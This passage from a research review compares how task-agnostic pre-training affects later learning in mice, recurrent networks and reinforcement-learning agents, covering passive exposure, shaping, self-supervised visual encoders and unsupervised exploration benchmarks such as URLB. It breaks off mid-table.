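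The exposure was task-agnostic only in that it included no reward, since each mouse saw the same two textures it later had to tell apart. Similarly, Erhan and colleagues pre-trained digit classifiers on the images they later used with labels. A harder test would expose mice to rocks and bricks and then train them on leaves and circles. The team had all four textures but reports no such group, so the benefit may be limited to familiar textures.

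Experiments on "latent learning", in which animals learn something without reward and show it only later, also exposed animals in advance to the maze or shapes used in the later task. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food at the end. Once food appeared, their errors quickly fell to the level of rats that had found food there from the start. In 1956 Gibson and Walk found that rats raised with circles and triangles on their cage walls later learned to tell these shapes apart faster than other rats.

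### Passive exposure to sounds

*Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* (Schmid, Haziq and colleagues, 2024) found a similar benefit in a hearing task. Mice heard a short sound and had to go to the left or right port depending on whether its pitch rose or fell. One group only practised the task. A second group also heard the sounds in their home cages during the weeks of practice, about 3,600 times a day. A third group heard them the same number of times, but before the main training began.

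Both exposed groups reached 70 percent correct sooner than the group without exposure (P = 0.01 and 0.006), and the two schedules did not differ detectably. Exposed mice also did better on intermediate sounds, which they had heard passively but never practised. The unexposed mice had caught up after three more weeks of training, so exposure changed how fast the mice learned but not their final performance, as in the visual experiment.

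These comparisons leave out nine of the 27 mice, which the researchers classed as slow learners by their scores. Selecting animals by the outcome under study can distort a comparison. The slow learners showed the same trend, but there were too few of them for a reliable test. At the end of the main stage, they got 66.5 percent correct without exposure, against 70.4 and 76.5 percent with it.

Schmid and colleagues then looked for network models that reproduced the benefit. During exposure, some of a model's weights changed by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. With weight decay, this rule turns a unit's weights toward the direction in which its inputs vary most. During practice, the model also learned from correct answers.

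Earlier exposure did not help a single-layer model. The Hebbian rule found the line along which the sounds differed, but exposure alone could not determine which end meant "left". Half the networks started practice with the correct answer and half with the opposite one, so the average benefit was zero. Exposure also did not help a two-layer model if the Hebbian rule changed only the readout. It sped up learning when the Hebbian rule changed the first layer and correct answers trained the readout.

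That benefit disappeared when the sounds varied most in a direction irrelevant to the task, and exposed networks did worse than networks that had only practised. For example, if the sounds differ greatly in loudness and only slightly in slope, a hidden unit trained by this rule will encode loudness, and the readout cannot recover the slope from it. The gain from pre-training in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks had the same limitation.

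A rule that preserved several directions of variation restored the benefit of exposure before practice, but not of exposure during practice. To match both schedules, Schmid and colleagues also let the correct answers change the first layer and spread the task's signal over 30 directions. They reached this model by revising the earlier ones, so its fit to the mice is weak evidence that the auditory system works this way. The earlier models' failures are more informative, because they show that exposure without feedback has to change the representation beneath the readout to help, and that it can do harm if it discards information the task requires.

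### Teaching the parts first

Animal trainers usually prepare an animal for a difficult task differently, by shaping. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* explains that an animal exploring at random almost never performs a long sequence of correct actions, so the trainer rewards it for simpler subtasks and makes them harder as it improves. Shaping is neither unsupervised nor task-agnostic, because the learner gets rewards or, in network studies, often correct answers, and the trainer chooses the subtasks because they are parts of the target task. It is still a useful comparison because the designer controls what the learner has learned before the target task, and can see what happens when it has learned the wrong thing.

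Makino (2022), in *Arithmetic value representation for hierarchical behavior composition*, found that pre-training on subtasks sped up learning of a task that combined them, in both mice and artificial agents. The agents solved the combined task by adding the action values they had learned for each subtask, and the mouse cortex showed a similar pattern. For example, if one subtask gives "left" and "right" values of 3 and 1, and the other gives them 0 and 1, the sums are 3 and 2, so the agent favours "left". More variable behaviour during pre-training improved later learning further, possibly because the learner tried actions that neither subtask required by itself.

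Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2024), in *Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals*, asked whether such preparation also changes the solution a network finds. Their target was a wagering task that Constantinople and other colleagues had earlier taught to rats. The rat learns how much water is on offer and then either waits for it or gives up and starts a new trial. The delay is unpredictable, and on some trials no water comes. The offers also change in unmarked blocks, some with mostly small rewards and some with mostly large ones. For a network facing the same choice, the best waiting time is

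t* = λ × [ log(R × p) − log(R_av × λ) ]

where R is the offer, p is the probability that it will arrive, λ is the average delay and R_av is the average reward earned in the block. With the average delay of 2.5 seconds used in the study, doubling the offer adds about 1.7 seconds to the best waiting time, and doubling the block's average reward subtracts the same amount. Waiting is more costly when better offers are likely to follow. An offer of 20 units occurs in every block, and rats do wait longer for it in a poor block than in a rich one.

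Hocker and colleagues pre-trained recurrent networks in a "kindergarten" of four exercises with correct answers supplied: remembering a value, counting time, integrating a series of inputs and inferring the current block. The networks then went through the shaping steps used with the rats, followed by the full task, in which they learned from reward. The pre-trained networks earned more reward than networks trained with shaping alone or without shaping, and only they adjusted to the blocks as the rats did. The other networks ignored the blocks or waited longer in the rich ones. Pre-training on irrelevant exercises did not produce the rats' behaviour either, which suggests that the content of the pre-training mattered, not just the amount.

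However, the exercises remained as extra terms in the training objective during the main task, so the benefit may have come partly from continued practice. In Jude and Hennig's maze, pre-training helped only if the network kept predicting wall colours during reward learning, and Hocker's networks may have needed similar support. Hocker's study shows that this preparation makes a network behave more like a rat. It did not vary what the rats had learned beforehand, so it does not show that rats acquire the strategy by learning the same four skills.

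A fuller version appeared in 2025. According to its abstract in Neuroscience News' *Kindergarten for AI*, pre-training substantially improved learning and supported the slow internal dynamics the networks needed to infer the block and value their options. The conference version had already reported that most of the attractors and similar features in one layer formed during the kindergarten stage. This agrees with Xu and Barak's account of inherited attractors, but here the designers had trained the network directly on the hidden quantity the later task required.

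*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports that networks learned three complex choice tasks in fewer trials after training on a simple choice task, and in fewer still after also training on a second task that involved risk. The networks with more relevant preparation also had more training overall. The study treats that extra experience as the variable being tested, but without a comparison stage of equally long, irrelevant training, it cannot separate the effect of the preparation's content from the effect of its amount.

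### Subtasks that taught the wrong rule

Training on one part of a task can be poor preparation for the whole task. Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, using a task in which mice smell the same odour twice. Each presentation lasts two seconds (short) or five (long). The mouse should lick after the second presentation on short-long and long-short trials, but not on short-short trials.

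Shaping usually has mice practise both kinds of rewarded trial, short-long and long-short, before they encounter short-short trials. Bowler and colleagues first gave networks the same preparation. Each network trained on 1,000 blocks of four trials, and with shaping, the first 300 blocks contained only rewarded types. These networks solved the full task reliably, while networks without shaping often responded too early on long-short trials. Networks shaped on only short-long trials did no better than those without shaping. Of those shaped on only long-short trials, some learned the task well and many failed, depending on their random starting weights and the noise during training.

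Short-long trials fit two rules equally well, "respond after a long odour" and "respond after the second odour if either was long". The first is simpler, but on a long-short trial it wrongly produces a response after the first odour. Practice with both trial types therefore rules out the simpler rule. The preparation affects later learning partly by determining which wrong rules still fit the animal's experience.

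Mice that had practised only short-long trials kept licking after the long odour throughout eight days on the full task, as the networks predicted. Most animals given the usual preparation mastered the task in that time. The mice were right on all the short-short and short-long trials and wrong on all the long-short ones, which made them 75 percent correct because half the trials were short-short and a quarter were of each other type. They may have found this strategy hard to abandon because it was right on most trials, even though it earned only about half of the available rewards.

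Bowler and colleagues also recorded from the medial entorhinal cortex, a region involved in tracking place and time. They trained a decoder to read elapsed time from one type of trial and tested it on the others. It worked fairly well in mice with the usual preparation, but much less well in mice with the narrow preparation. The networks showed the same difference. Practising two types of trial apparently encouraged a shared code for time, which the learner could keep when the third type appeared.

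The study shows that narrow preparation led to worse performance than better shaping did, but not that it is worse than no preparation. Networks with narrow preparation performed about as badly as those with none, and the study had no comparable group of unprepared mice because mice need extensive shaping to learn this task at all.

Even with good preparation, the networks and mice did not learn the intended rule, which was to lick when the two odours differed in duration. The trained networks also responded to two long odours, two medium ones, and a single odour lasting ten seconds. Well-trained mice licked on all three kinds of trial too, although none brought a reward. On the familiar trials, the rule the animals learned had produced the same responses as the intended one.

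The component tasks chosen for pre-training can also misrepresent how a later task is organised. In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical*, Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to move a simulated arm from any point to any other, then froze the recurrent part and trained a separate input network on particular reaching tasks. On two tasks with one target at a time, the pre-trained networks' activity resembled recordings from primate motor cortex more closely than that of networks trained directly on each task. When two targets appeared together and the arm had to visit both, the directly trained networks' activity was closer to the recordings.

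Bu and colleagues conclude that the brain plans a two-reach sequence as a unit instead of joining two separate reaches. Freezing the recurrent connections may also have contributed to the result, because the pre-trained networks could not reorganise them for the new task. The comparison measures how closely the networks resembled a brain, not how well or how fast they learned.

### When learning the parts saves time

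In *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) calculated how much time component training can save in a simple model of learning from reward. The learner makes T choices per episode and gets a reward only if all of them are correct. Each choice depends on several skills, whose outputs the learner combines using a set of weights. It can learn the skills and the weights together, or master each skill separately and then learn to combine them.

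A beginner guesses each choice with probability ½, so with T = 8 it earns a reward once in 256 episodes. This makes learning time grow exponentially with T. If the step sizes are 1 and constant factors are left out, the approximate learning times are

- one skill by itself: 2^(T−2) / (T − 2)
- combining skills already mastered: P₀^(2−T) / (T − 1)
- two skills and their weights together: [ 2^(T−2) / (T − 2) ] / (a₁² + a₂²)

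P₀ is the probability of a correct choice when the learner has mastered the skills but not yet adjusted the weights. The number a₁ is the initial weight on the first skill multiplied by the weight the task requires, and a₂ is the same product for the second skill.

Suppose the task requires weights of 0.97 and 0.26 on two skills, but the learner starts with 0.26 and 0.97. For each skill, the required weight times the starting weight is about 0.25, and P₀ is ⅔. With T = 8, each skill takes 10.7 units of time to learn and combining them takes 1.6, for a total of 23. Learning everything together takes about 85. A learner that starts by giving little weight to the most important skill therefore gains a lot from practising it separately.

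If the initial weights are already correct, the same formulas give about 21 units for learning the parts first and 12 for learning everything together. Direct training can then improve both skills in the same episodes, whereas separate training has to improve them one after the other. These figures are rough approximations, but they match Lee and colleagues' simulations in one important respect, which is that the advantage of component training grows with episode length and with the mismatch in the initial weights.

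Separate training also made learning more robust to noise. In simulations where updates to the skills had little noise but updates to the weights had a lot, learners that had mastered the skills first could still learn the combined task. Direct training, which has to deal with both sources of error at once, failed.

The model stores each skill in its own module and assumes that the skills are unrelated. Practising one skill therefore cannot damage another or teach a misleading shortcut, and the order of practice makes no difference. Lee and colleagues expect order to matter when skills overlap. The theory does not cover the mice that learned to lick after every long odour, because their early practice changed the same behaviour they later had to correct in the full task.

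## Game and control agents whose visual encoder is pre-trained on recorded data

Practising skills separately, as in Lee and colleagues' model, requires a designer who knows which skills the task needs. Agents that learn from pixels almost always need the skill of turning images into useful features. A designer can pre-train the encoder, the part of the network that does this, on a fixed set of recorded images and actions without rewards. Reinforcement learning then trains the layers that choose actions, and sometimes the encoder too.

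### Predicting, inferring and reaching

Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, combined three objectives in a method called SGI. None of them uses the score of the game:

1. The encoder turns a screen into a list of numbers, its encoding. A second network predicts the next encoding from this one and the recorded action, then continues from its own prediction to look further ahead. The error of each prediction is −cos(p, y), where p is the predicted encoding and y is the encoding of the screen that actually followed, computed by a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.
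2. A classifier receives the encodings of two successive screens and has to name the action taken between them.
3. The encoding of another recorded screen, with some noise added, becomes a goal g. Artificial rewards then train an estimate Q(s, a, g) of how useful action a is in state s for reaching that goal.

Gradient descent reduces the sum of the three errors. In the second stage, the agent learns to play an Atari game from the game's score. Training still includes the first objective, and the learning rate for the pre-trained weights drops to a hundredth of its earlier value.

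The test covered 26 games and allowed 100,000 steps in each, about two hours of play. Each game's result is (agent − random) / (human − random), so 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a human tester. The table gives the median and mean over the games.

| Source of the recordings | Encoder | Recorded steps | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Small, three layers | 0 | 0.415 | 0.704 |
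| No pre-training | ResNet | 0 | 0.343 | 0.565 |
| Random play | ResNet | 6 million | 0.326 | 0.888 |
| Agent exploring without the game's reward | ResNet | 6 million | 0.456 | 0.838 |
| Reward-trained agents, early in training | ResNet | 5 million | 0.589 | 1.144 |
| Reward-trained agent, throughout training | ResNet | 3 million | 0.679 | 1.149 |
| Reward-trained agent, throughout training | Small, three layers | 3 million | 0.423 | 0.914 |
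| Reward-trained agent, throughout training | Larger ResNet | 6 million | 0.753 | 1.598 |

With the best recordings, pre-training nearly doubled the median of the standard ResNet, from 0.343 to 0.679. Without pre-training, however, the small network did better than the ResNet, reaching 0.415, so that is the fairer baseline. (The 0.415 comes from an earlier agent that Schwarzer and colleagues describe as roughly equivalent to theirs.) Pre-training raised the small network's mean but hardly changed its median, so most of the benefit came from making a larger network usable with little task experience.

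The source of the recordings mattered just as much. Pre-training on random play left the median score about the same, though it improved the score in 16 of the 26 games. The two best sources were recordings of agents learning the same games from reward. SGI's objectives don't use reward, but reward shaped how those agents played and therefore which screens the encoder was trained on, so the best results are only partly task-agnostic.

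Copying expert play cannot explain the gain from the early recordings, because the agents that produced them had a median score of only 0.028. Imitation is still a strong alternative to SGI. When Schwarzer and colleagues pre-trained the ResNet to reproduce the actions in the best recordings, it reached 0.548 after the same fine-tuning. Its gain over the ResNet without pre-training was about three-fifths as large as SGI's.

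Pre-training on the first objective alone gave a median of only 0.009. An encoder can satisfy that objective by giving every screen the same encoding, since the cosine is then always 1. This failure is called representational collapse. The second objective penalises it because identical encodings carry no information about which action occurred. The second objective alone gave a median of 0.411, and combining the two gave 0.629.

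The results also depended on the encoder's learning rate in the second stage. The median was 0.679 with a reduced rate, 0.499 with a frozen encoder, and 0.429 with an ordinary rate. As in Jude and Hennig's maze, continued prediction helped, and the median fell to 0.452 without it. Unlike the maze networks, these agents still benefited from pre-training when they were trained only on reward in the second stage, since the same agent scored 0.161 when trained from scratch.

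### Matching an image with a slightly later one

Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC) prevents collapse without using actions. Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, train the encoder as follows:

1. Take a batch of recorded images and, for each one, the image a few steps later. (*On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023) follows them in using three steps.)
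2. Shift every image by a few pixels in a random direction.
3. Encode each earlier image, compress the result into a short code c, and let a small network h adjust it toward the later image's code, p = c + h(c).
4. Compute the codes of the later images with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.
5. Score every pairing of an earlier image i with a later image j by lᵢⱼ = pᵢWcⱼ, where W is a learned matrix, and reduce the average of

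−log [ exp(lᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lᵢⱼ) ]

In a batch of three, suppose the correct pairing scores 2 and the two wrong ones score 0. The fraction is 7.39 / 9.39, or 0.79, and the error is 0.24. If all images had the same code, the three scores would be equal and the error would be 1.10, so the encoder can only reduce the error by giving different images different codes.

Stooke and colleagues pre-trained encoders on recordings from partly trained agents, froze them, and trained new agents on top by reinforcement learning. The frozen encoders matched or outperformed end-to-end training in all four simulated control tasks tested, a 3D maze and a laser-tag game, and outperformed it in three of four Atari games. Features learned without reward can evidently be good enough for control. The comparison does not show that pre-training reduces the total experience needed, because the recordings came from agents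 that had already learned part of the same task, and the end-to-end agents did not have these recordings.

A further experiment removed that advantage by training the encoder with ATC on the agent's own recent experience, while reward trained only the layers above it. This method matched or beat end-to-end training in all six control tasks and in five of eight Atari games, but did worse in Breakout and Space Invaders. In laser tag, a beginner often sees opponents but rarely tags one. The agent that learned from reward alone stayed at a score of zero, while the encoder trained with ATC could learn what opponents look like before any reward arrived.

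An encoder's accuracy at matching images did not predict how well the agent played. Most encoders picked the right image out of hundreds more than 90 percent of the time, but agents using some of them played much better than others. In Breakout, a weak encoder responded mainly to the paddle. After the researchers added random image shifts and put neighbouring frames in the same batch, the encoder responded most strongly near the ball, as an encoder trained on the game's reward does. Neighbouring frames look nearly identical except for small moving objects, so the encoder must attend to the ball to tell them apart.

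ATC also did less well when the agent had little time to learn. In Schwarzer and colleagues' 100,000-step Atari test, their implementation of ATC reached a median score of 0.204 when pre-trained on the best recordings. Their ResNet agent without pre-training had a higher median, 0.343, but a lower mean.

### The same steps spent on the task itself

Pre-training on recorded data takes extra steps on the task if the data must first be collected. To account for those steps, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, compared pre-trained agents with agents that spent the same total number of steps on the task. They recorded 100,000 steps from an agent learning the task, trained an encoder on the images, and then trained a new agent with that encoder for another 100,000 steps.

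On cartpole swing-up, where a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it, an agent whose encoder had already learned to reconstruct images scored 759. An agent that learned to reconstruct images and act at the same time scored 389 after 100,000 steps. This 370-point difference overstates the benefit of pre-training because the two agents also learned differently in the second stage. The pre-trained agent used plain reinforcement learning on randomly cropped images, which scored 563 without pre-training. Pre-training the encoder therefore added 196 points. Training the plain agent for another 100,000 steps raised its score by 288 points, to 851.

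The table shows the same comparison for all six tasks, averaged over the middle half of ten seeds.

| Task | Plain agent, 100,000 steps | Pre-trained agent, 100,000 + 100,000 steps | Plain agent, 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 541 | 915 | 945 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 563 | 759 | 851 |
| Cheetah run | 172 | 420 | 424 |
| Finger spin | 725 | 870 | 869 |
| Reacher | 654 | 758 | 912 |
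| Walker | 422 | 308 | 658 |

With equal budgets, pre-training never gave a clear advantage. The two methods scored similarly on ball in cup, cheetah and finger spin, and the agent without pre-training scored much higher on reacher and walker. The standard deviation between seeds was as high as 378 points, so the small differences mean little. Li and colleagues conclude that the apparent advantage of pre-training on these tasks comes from access to extra data.

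If the recordings already exist, however, the relevant baseline is the plain agent with 100,000 steps. The pre-trained agent beat it on five of the six tasks but scored lower on walker. Pre-training on recordings of random movement reduced the walker score further, to 108, but on cartpole it worked almost as well as pre-training on recordings from a learning agent (736 against 759). A simulated walker that moves at random rarely stands up, so its recordings contain few of the scenes a walking agent will see.

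Kadavath, Paradis and Yao (2021), in *Pretraining & Reinforcement Learning*, ran a smaller equal-budget test. They allowed 80,000 steps in total and spent up to 20,000 of them collecting data for pre-training. The results were inconclusive, partly because they pre-trained the encoder for a fixed number of passes through the data, so it also got much less training when the dataset was smaller.

### Images from somewhere else

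The same study tested whether the pre-training images have to resemble the task. One encoder learned to classify ImageNet photographs, which don't resemble a simulated robot. Another learned to infer the action taken between two images, using 200,000 random steps in the task's own environment. Each agent then had 80,000 steps to learn a control task.

Pre-training on the photographs gave no lasting benefit on cheetah or walker, and the walker agent finished below its baseline after a faster start. On reacher, in which an arm has to touch a ball, it raised the final score by more than 200 points. Images unrelated to the task can therefore help, but not reliably. Pre-training on the task's own scenes helped on all three tasks. Kadavath and colleagues used only three seeds, and the two kinds of encoder also differed in architecture and training objective, so the difference in results cannot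 be attributed to the images alone.

Another part of the experiment varied the pre-training environment while keeping the objective and architecture the same. Reacher and walker agents benefited from pre-training on action inference in any of the three environments, though most from their own. The cheetah agent benefited only from cheetah data. Pre-training on data from either of the other environments made it perform worse than starting from random weights.

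Stooke and colleagues found a similar limit in Atari. They pre-trained an encoder on seven games, froze it and used it to learn an eighth. On most games, the agent did worse than with an encoder pre-trained on the game itself, but still much better than with a frozen random encoder. In the control suite, where tasks share a visual style, an encoder pre-trained on four tasks matched or beat end-to-end training on four others. Even when the encoder was pre-trained on all eight Atari games, the agent did worse on three of them than with an encoder pre-trained on that game alone. Doubling the number of filters in each layer recovered part of the loss, so the loss came partly from the games sharing limited capacity.

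### Layers that transfer and layers that must adapt

An encoder can capture all the information a task requires and still be a poor basis for learning. Arnold and Sha (2023) showed this in *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, using a simple game in which a block must jump over an obstacle. The best policy is to jump when the obstacle is exactly 14 pixels away and otherwise to move right. They pre-trained an encoder by reinforcement learning on 70 obstacle positions, froze it, and used it to train an agent on 70 other positions. The agent did worse than one trained from scratch.

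The frozen features contained enough information to choose the right action, since a linear readout trained on the correct answers did so every time. But the agent had to learn that readout from reward, which was difficult because states requiring different actions lay close together. On average, 91.4 percent of a state's five nearest neighbours required the same action as that state. Fine-tuning raised this to 98.8 percent, compared with 83.0 percent for a random encoder. Studies that judge pre-training by what a readout can decode should therefore be read with caution, because an agent may still be slow to learn from decodable information.

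To find out which layers had to change, Arnold and Sha trained a linear readout on each layer to predict the value of actions, before and after fine-tuning. Predictions from the early layers were almost equally good before and after, while those from the later layers improved. They then froze the encoder up to a chosen layer and fine-tuned the rest. In the jumping game, they could freeze all three convolutional layers without hurting performance. When a simulated walker that had learned to walk had to run, they could freeze the first two of four layers, which worked slightly better than freezing only the first.

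Both of those encoders had learned from reward on closely related tasks. A third test examined task-agnostic pre-training, with an agent that used an encoder trained on ImageNet photographs to navigate realistic indoor scenes. Full fine-tuning was no better than freezing the encoder, and the learning rate selected in the search for good settings was so small that the encoder barely changed. Freezing the first seven or eight blocks and fine-tuning the rest clearly improved both the speed of learning and the final result. This is difficult to apply in practice because Arnold and Sha chose where to stop freezing by looking at an encoder they had already fine-tuned on the task.

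### General vision models in agents that plan

By 2025 researchers often used a large, publicly available vision model instead of pre-training an encoder for each project. Two common choices are CLIP, trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, trained on images alone. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) reviews earlier studies of agents that imitate demonstrations or learn directly from reward. A pre-trained vision model sped up learning or helped the agent cope with unfamiliar scenes in most of the studies that measured those effects.

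Model-based agents gave a different result. These agents learn to predict how their encodings will change and what reward will follow, and use the predictions to plan or to practise in imagined episodes. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the encoders of two leading agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, with frozen pre-trained vision models followed by a trainable linear layer. Across ten control, manipulation and navigation tasks, agents with encoders trained from scratch usually learned at least as fast as those with pre-trained encoders. They also did better on average when tested on colours, sizes and object arrangements not seen in training.

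Unsuitable images cannot be the whole explanation, because auto-encoders pre-trained on the tasks' own images did no better. Schneider and colleagues suspect that the frozen encodings do not represent reward well. Among agents with different encoders in one task, those with larger errors in predicting reward tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.66), while errors in predicting the next encoding had little relation to performance (−0.22). Unlike a frozen encoder, one trained from scratch inside DreamerV3 learns partly from the reward predictions, so it can adjust its features to improve them.

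Fine-tuning should restore the advantage in learning speed if freezing the encoder removed it. Jones and colleagues tested this with DreamerV3 on two tasks, picking up objects from a table and driving on a simulated highway. They used CLIP and DINOv2 encoders that were frozen, fine-tuned in the last quarter of their layers, or fully fine-tuned. None of the six resulting agents learned significantly faster than the agent with the standard encoder trained from scratch, although with three seeds per agent the test could have missed a moderate difference.

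The pre-trained encoders had a large advantage when the scene changed in a way that had never varied during training. On a darker wooden table, the agent trained from scratch did worse than choosing actions at random, while the partly fine-tuned DINOv2 agent lost 28 percent of its return. In rain, fog and darkness on the highway, the agent trained from scratch lost 87 percent of its return, and the frozen DINOv2 agent lost 33 percent.

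This can be reconciled with the negative result of 2024. Schneider and colleagues trained their agents on 80 percent of the possible variations and tested them on the other 20 percent, so the agents could learn from training itself to ignore such differences. Jones and colleagues also found that an encoder trained from scratch did better than pre-trained ones when only objects and positions were held out. If a table always looks the same in training, the agent has no reason to learn to ignore the table's texture, so the agent's behaviour on a new table depends on the encoder's inductive bias.

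The pre-trained encoders were also 4 to 17 times larger than the standard one and received sharper images. These differences may have made them more robust but were not enough on their own, because the fully fine-tuned versions had the same size and images and still failed on the dark table and in the worst weather. Those versions had also lost most of their ability to distinguish ImageNet categories. Among the six pre-trained agents, those that kept more of this ability performed better in the hardest scenes (correlations of 0.92 for driving and 0.86 for the table). However, the partly fine-tuned encoder did better than the frozen one, which kept all of this ability, in three of four comparisons.

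## Agents that explore without reward before they are given a task

An agent can gather its own pre-training data by acting in the environment where it will later face a task, whereas Jones and colleagues' vision models learned from images that other people had collected. While the agent explores, it is trained on an intrinsic reward computed from its own experience. It then begins the task with a policy as well as an encoder.

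### Three kinds of intrinsic reward

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) groups intrinsic rewards into three families. In the formulas below, z is the agent's encoding of its observations.

A prediction-error reward is high where the agent cannot yet predict what its actions will do:

r = ‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

Here g is a network that learns to predict the next encoding from the current one and the action.

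A coverage reward is high in places unlike those the agent has seen before:

r = ‖zₜ₊₁ − NNₖ(zₜ₊₁)‖

NNₖ is the k-th nearest encoding in a sample of earlier experience. This reward increases the entropy of the agent's state visits, −Σ p(s) log p(s), which is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state.

A skill reward is high when the agent's behaviour reveals which skill it is performing. The agent receives a random label w, and a classifier q has to guess the label from the states the agent visits:

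r = log q(w | z) − log p(w)

Maximising this reward raises the mutual information between labels and states, meaning how much one reveals about the other.

Suppose an agent starts in the centre of a room of three by three cells and can move in four directions or stay put. A lamp in the top right corner flickers at random, and the agent sees it only from that cell. An agent rewarded for prediction error soon learns what every move does, but it can never predict the lamp. If "on" is 1 and "off" is 0, its best guess is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 at every step, so it ends up standing in that corner. One method, Disagreement, avoids this by rewarding the variance among several predictors, which falls to zero once they all learn to guess 0.5. If the coverage reward depends only on position, the agent learns to visit all nine cells equally often, which gives an entropy of log 9, or 2.20,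 against 0 for standing still. With four labels, a skill agent can go to a different corner for each, so that the classifier is always right and the reward is log 4, or 1.39, against 0 if the agent ignores its label.

If a task now rewards the agent for staying in the bottom left corner, one of the four skills already goes there and stays. The wandering agent finds the corner quickly but has to learn to stop there, and the prediction-error agent starts by walking to the opposite corner. If the reward is halfway along a wall, none of the four skills solves the task.

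### A common test

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) compares eight such methods on twelve tasks. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run or flip, a four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run or jump, and a robot arm has to reach one of four positions. The agent receives coordinates (states) in one version of the benchmark and camera images (pixels) in the other. For each type of input, the methods use the same reinforcement learning algorithm and differ mainly in the intrinsic reward. The agent explores without task reward for up to two million steps and then gets 100,000 steps with the reward of one task. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights of both the policy and the critic, the network that estimates values.

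The table shows average scores over ten seeds after two million steps of exploration. ICM and RND reward the agent for prediction error, which in RND is the error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. APT rewards the agent for coverage.

| Starting weights | Walker, walk (states) | Quadruped, walk (states) | Arm, bottom left (states) | Walker, walk (pixels) | Quadruped, walk (pixels) | Arm, bottom left (pixels) |
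|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 748 | 229 | 72 | 141 | 151 | 23 |
| ICM | 713 | 143 | 106 | 274 | 231 | 72 |
| Disagreement | 782 | 721 | 134 | 424 | 145 | 106 |
| RND | 828 | 826 | 101 | 321 | 294 | 39 |
| APT | 759 | 434 | 88 | 35 | 122 | 0 |

No method beat random initialisation on every task. RND did better on all six tasks in the table, but from states it scored slightly lower on two of the other arm tasks. APT was among the leading methods from states but did worse than random initialisation on all three pixel tasks. Laskin and colleagues conclude that random initialisation was competitive with most methods from states, although some gains on the quadruped were very large. From pixels, random initialisation did much worse. Coordinates already describe the robot's situation almost perfectly, so pre-training can add little to the representation and must help mainly through behaviour.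 An agent that sees images also has to learn features, and 100,000 steps of reward provide little data for learning them.

Skill methods did worst overall. With states as input, DIAYN, which learns 16 skills, scored 31 on reaching the bottom right, compared with 117 for random weights. Laskin and colleagues suspect that a small set of skills is easiest to tell apart if each is a different way of lying on the ground. This problem did not show up in earlier tests because they ended an episode when the robot fell over. That rule kept the robot upright, so the supposedly reward-free training included information about the later task.

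The best methods reached 40 to 70 percent of the score of an agent trained on the task itself for two million steps. For a single task, training on it directly is therefore the better use of two million steps. Exploration becomes attractive when several tasks can use the same pre-trained agent. Four tasks with one robot need 2.4 million steps in total with pre-training and 8 million without, though the pre-trained agents would still perform worse.

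### When more exploration lowers later performance

More exploration often failed to help. Laskin and colleagues plotted later performance against the length of pre-training for each combination of method family, robot and input type. In nine of the 18 combinations, performance stayed flat or fell as pre-training got longer. On walking from pixels, ICM's score fell from 302 after 100,000 steps of exploration to 274 after two million, while Disagreement's rose from 192 to 424.

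*Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) reports a clearer decline. Its method, Proto-RL, trains an encoder together with 512 prototypes, which are reference points spread over the space of encodings. From one image, the network predicts which prototypes the next image will resemble. The prototypes also improve the coverage reward, because drawing comparison points evenly from all of them ensures that newly discovered places are represented. After exploration, the researchers freeze the encoder and train an agent on the task.

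Yarats and colleagues compared 200,000, 500,000 and one million steps of exploration, each followed by 500,000 steps on the task. The baselines explored at random, by prediction error or by coverage without prototypes. On Walker Run, these baselines performed worse the longer they had explored. Yarats and colleagues suggest that the encoders had overfitted to the data the agents collected. The encoders were frozen during the task, so later training cannot have damaged them, and the problem was probably in the features. The paper reports this decline for only one of the three tasks.

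Proto-RL explored for 500,000 steps and then trained on the task for another 500,000. In six of eight environments, it outperformed an agent that spent all one million steps on the task. Li and colleagues had found no such advantage for encoders trained on recorded images. However, Proto-RL also kept a small coverage reward during the task, and removing that reward lowered its scores, especially where task rewards were sparse. Some of the gain therefore came from continued exploration. In URLB, where fine-tuning was one-fifth as long, Proto-RL scored 138 on quadruped walking from pixels, slightly below an agent that started from random weights.

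### Reusing a model of the world

An agent's policy and critic depend on the reward it has been pursuing, but the way its body moves does not. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) therefore pre-trained a world model, the part of a model-based agent that predicts the results of its actions. Their agent was based on DreamerV2.

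They tested which parts were worth keeping:

- The world model gave the largest improvement, so they always kept it and continued to train it on the task.
- The critic always made results worse, because it had learned to predict intrinsic rewards of a different size and meaning. They replaced it with a new one.
- The policy helped a little on the walker and a lot on the quadruped, where almost every movement changes the reward. It did harm on the arm, where reward is sparse and a habit of moving far away can miss the target. They kept it for the two walking robots only.

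The table shows the average score as a percentage of URLB's reference agents. Every agent had 100,000 frames of the task.

| Agent | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Without a world model, no pre-training | 17.7 |
| Without a world model, pre-trained with Disagreement | 39.0 |
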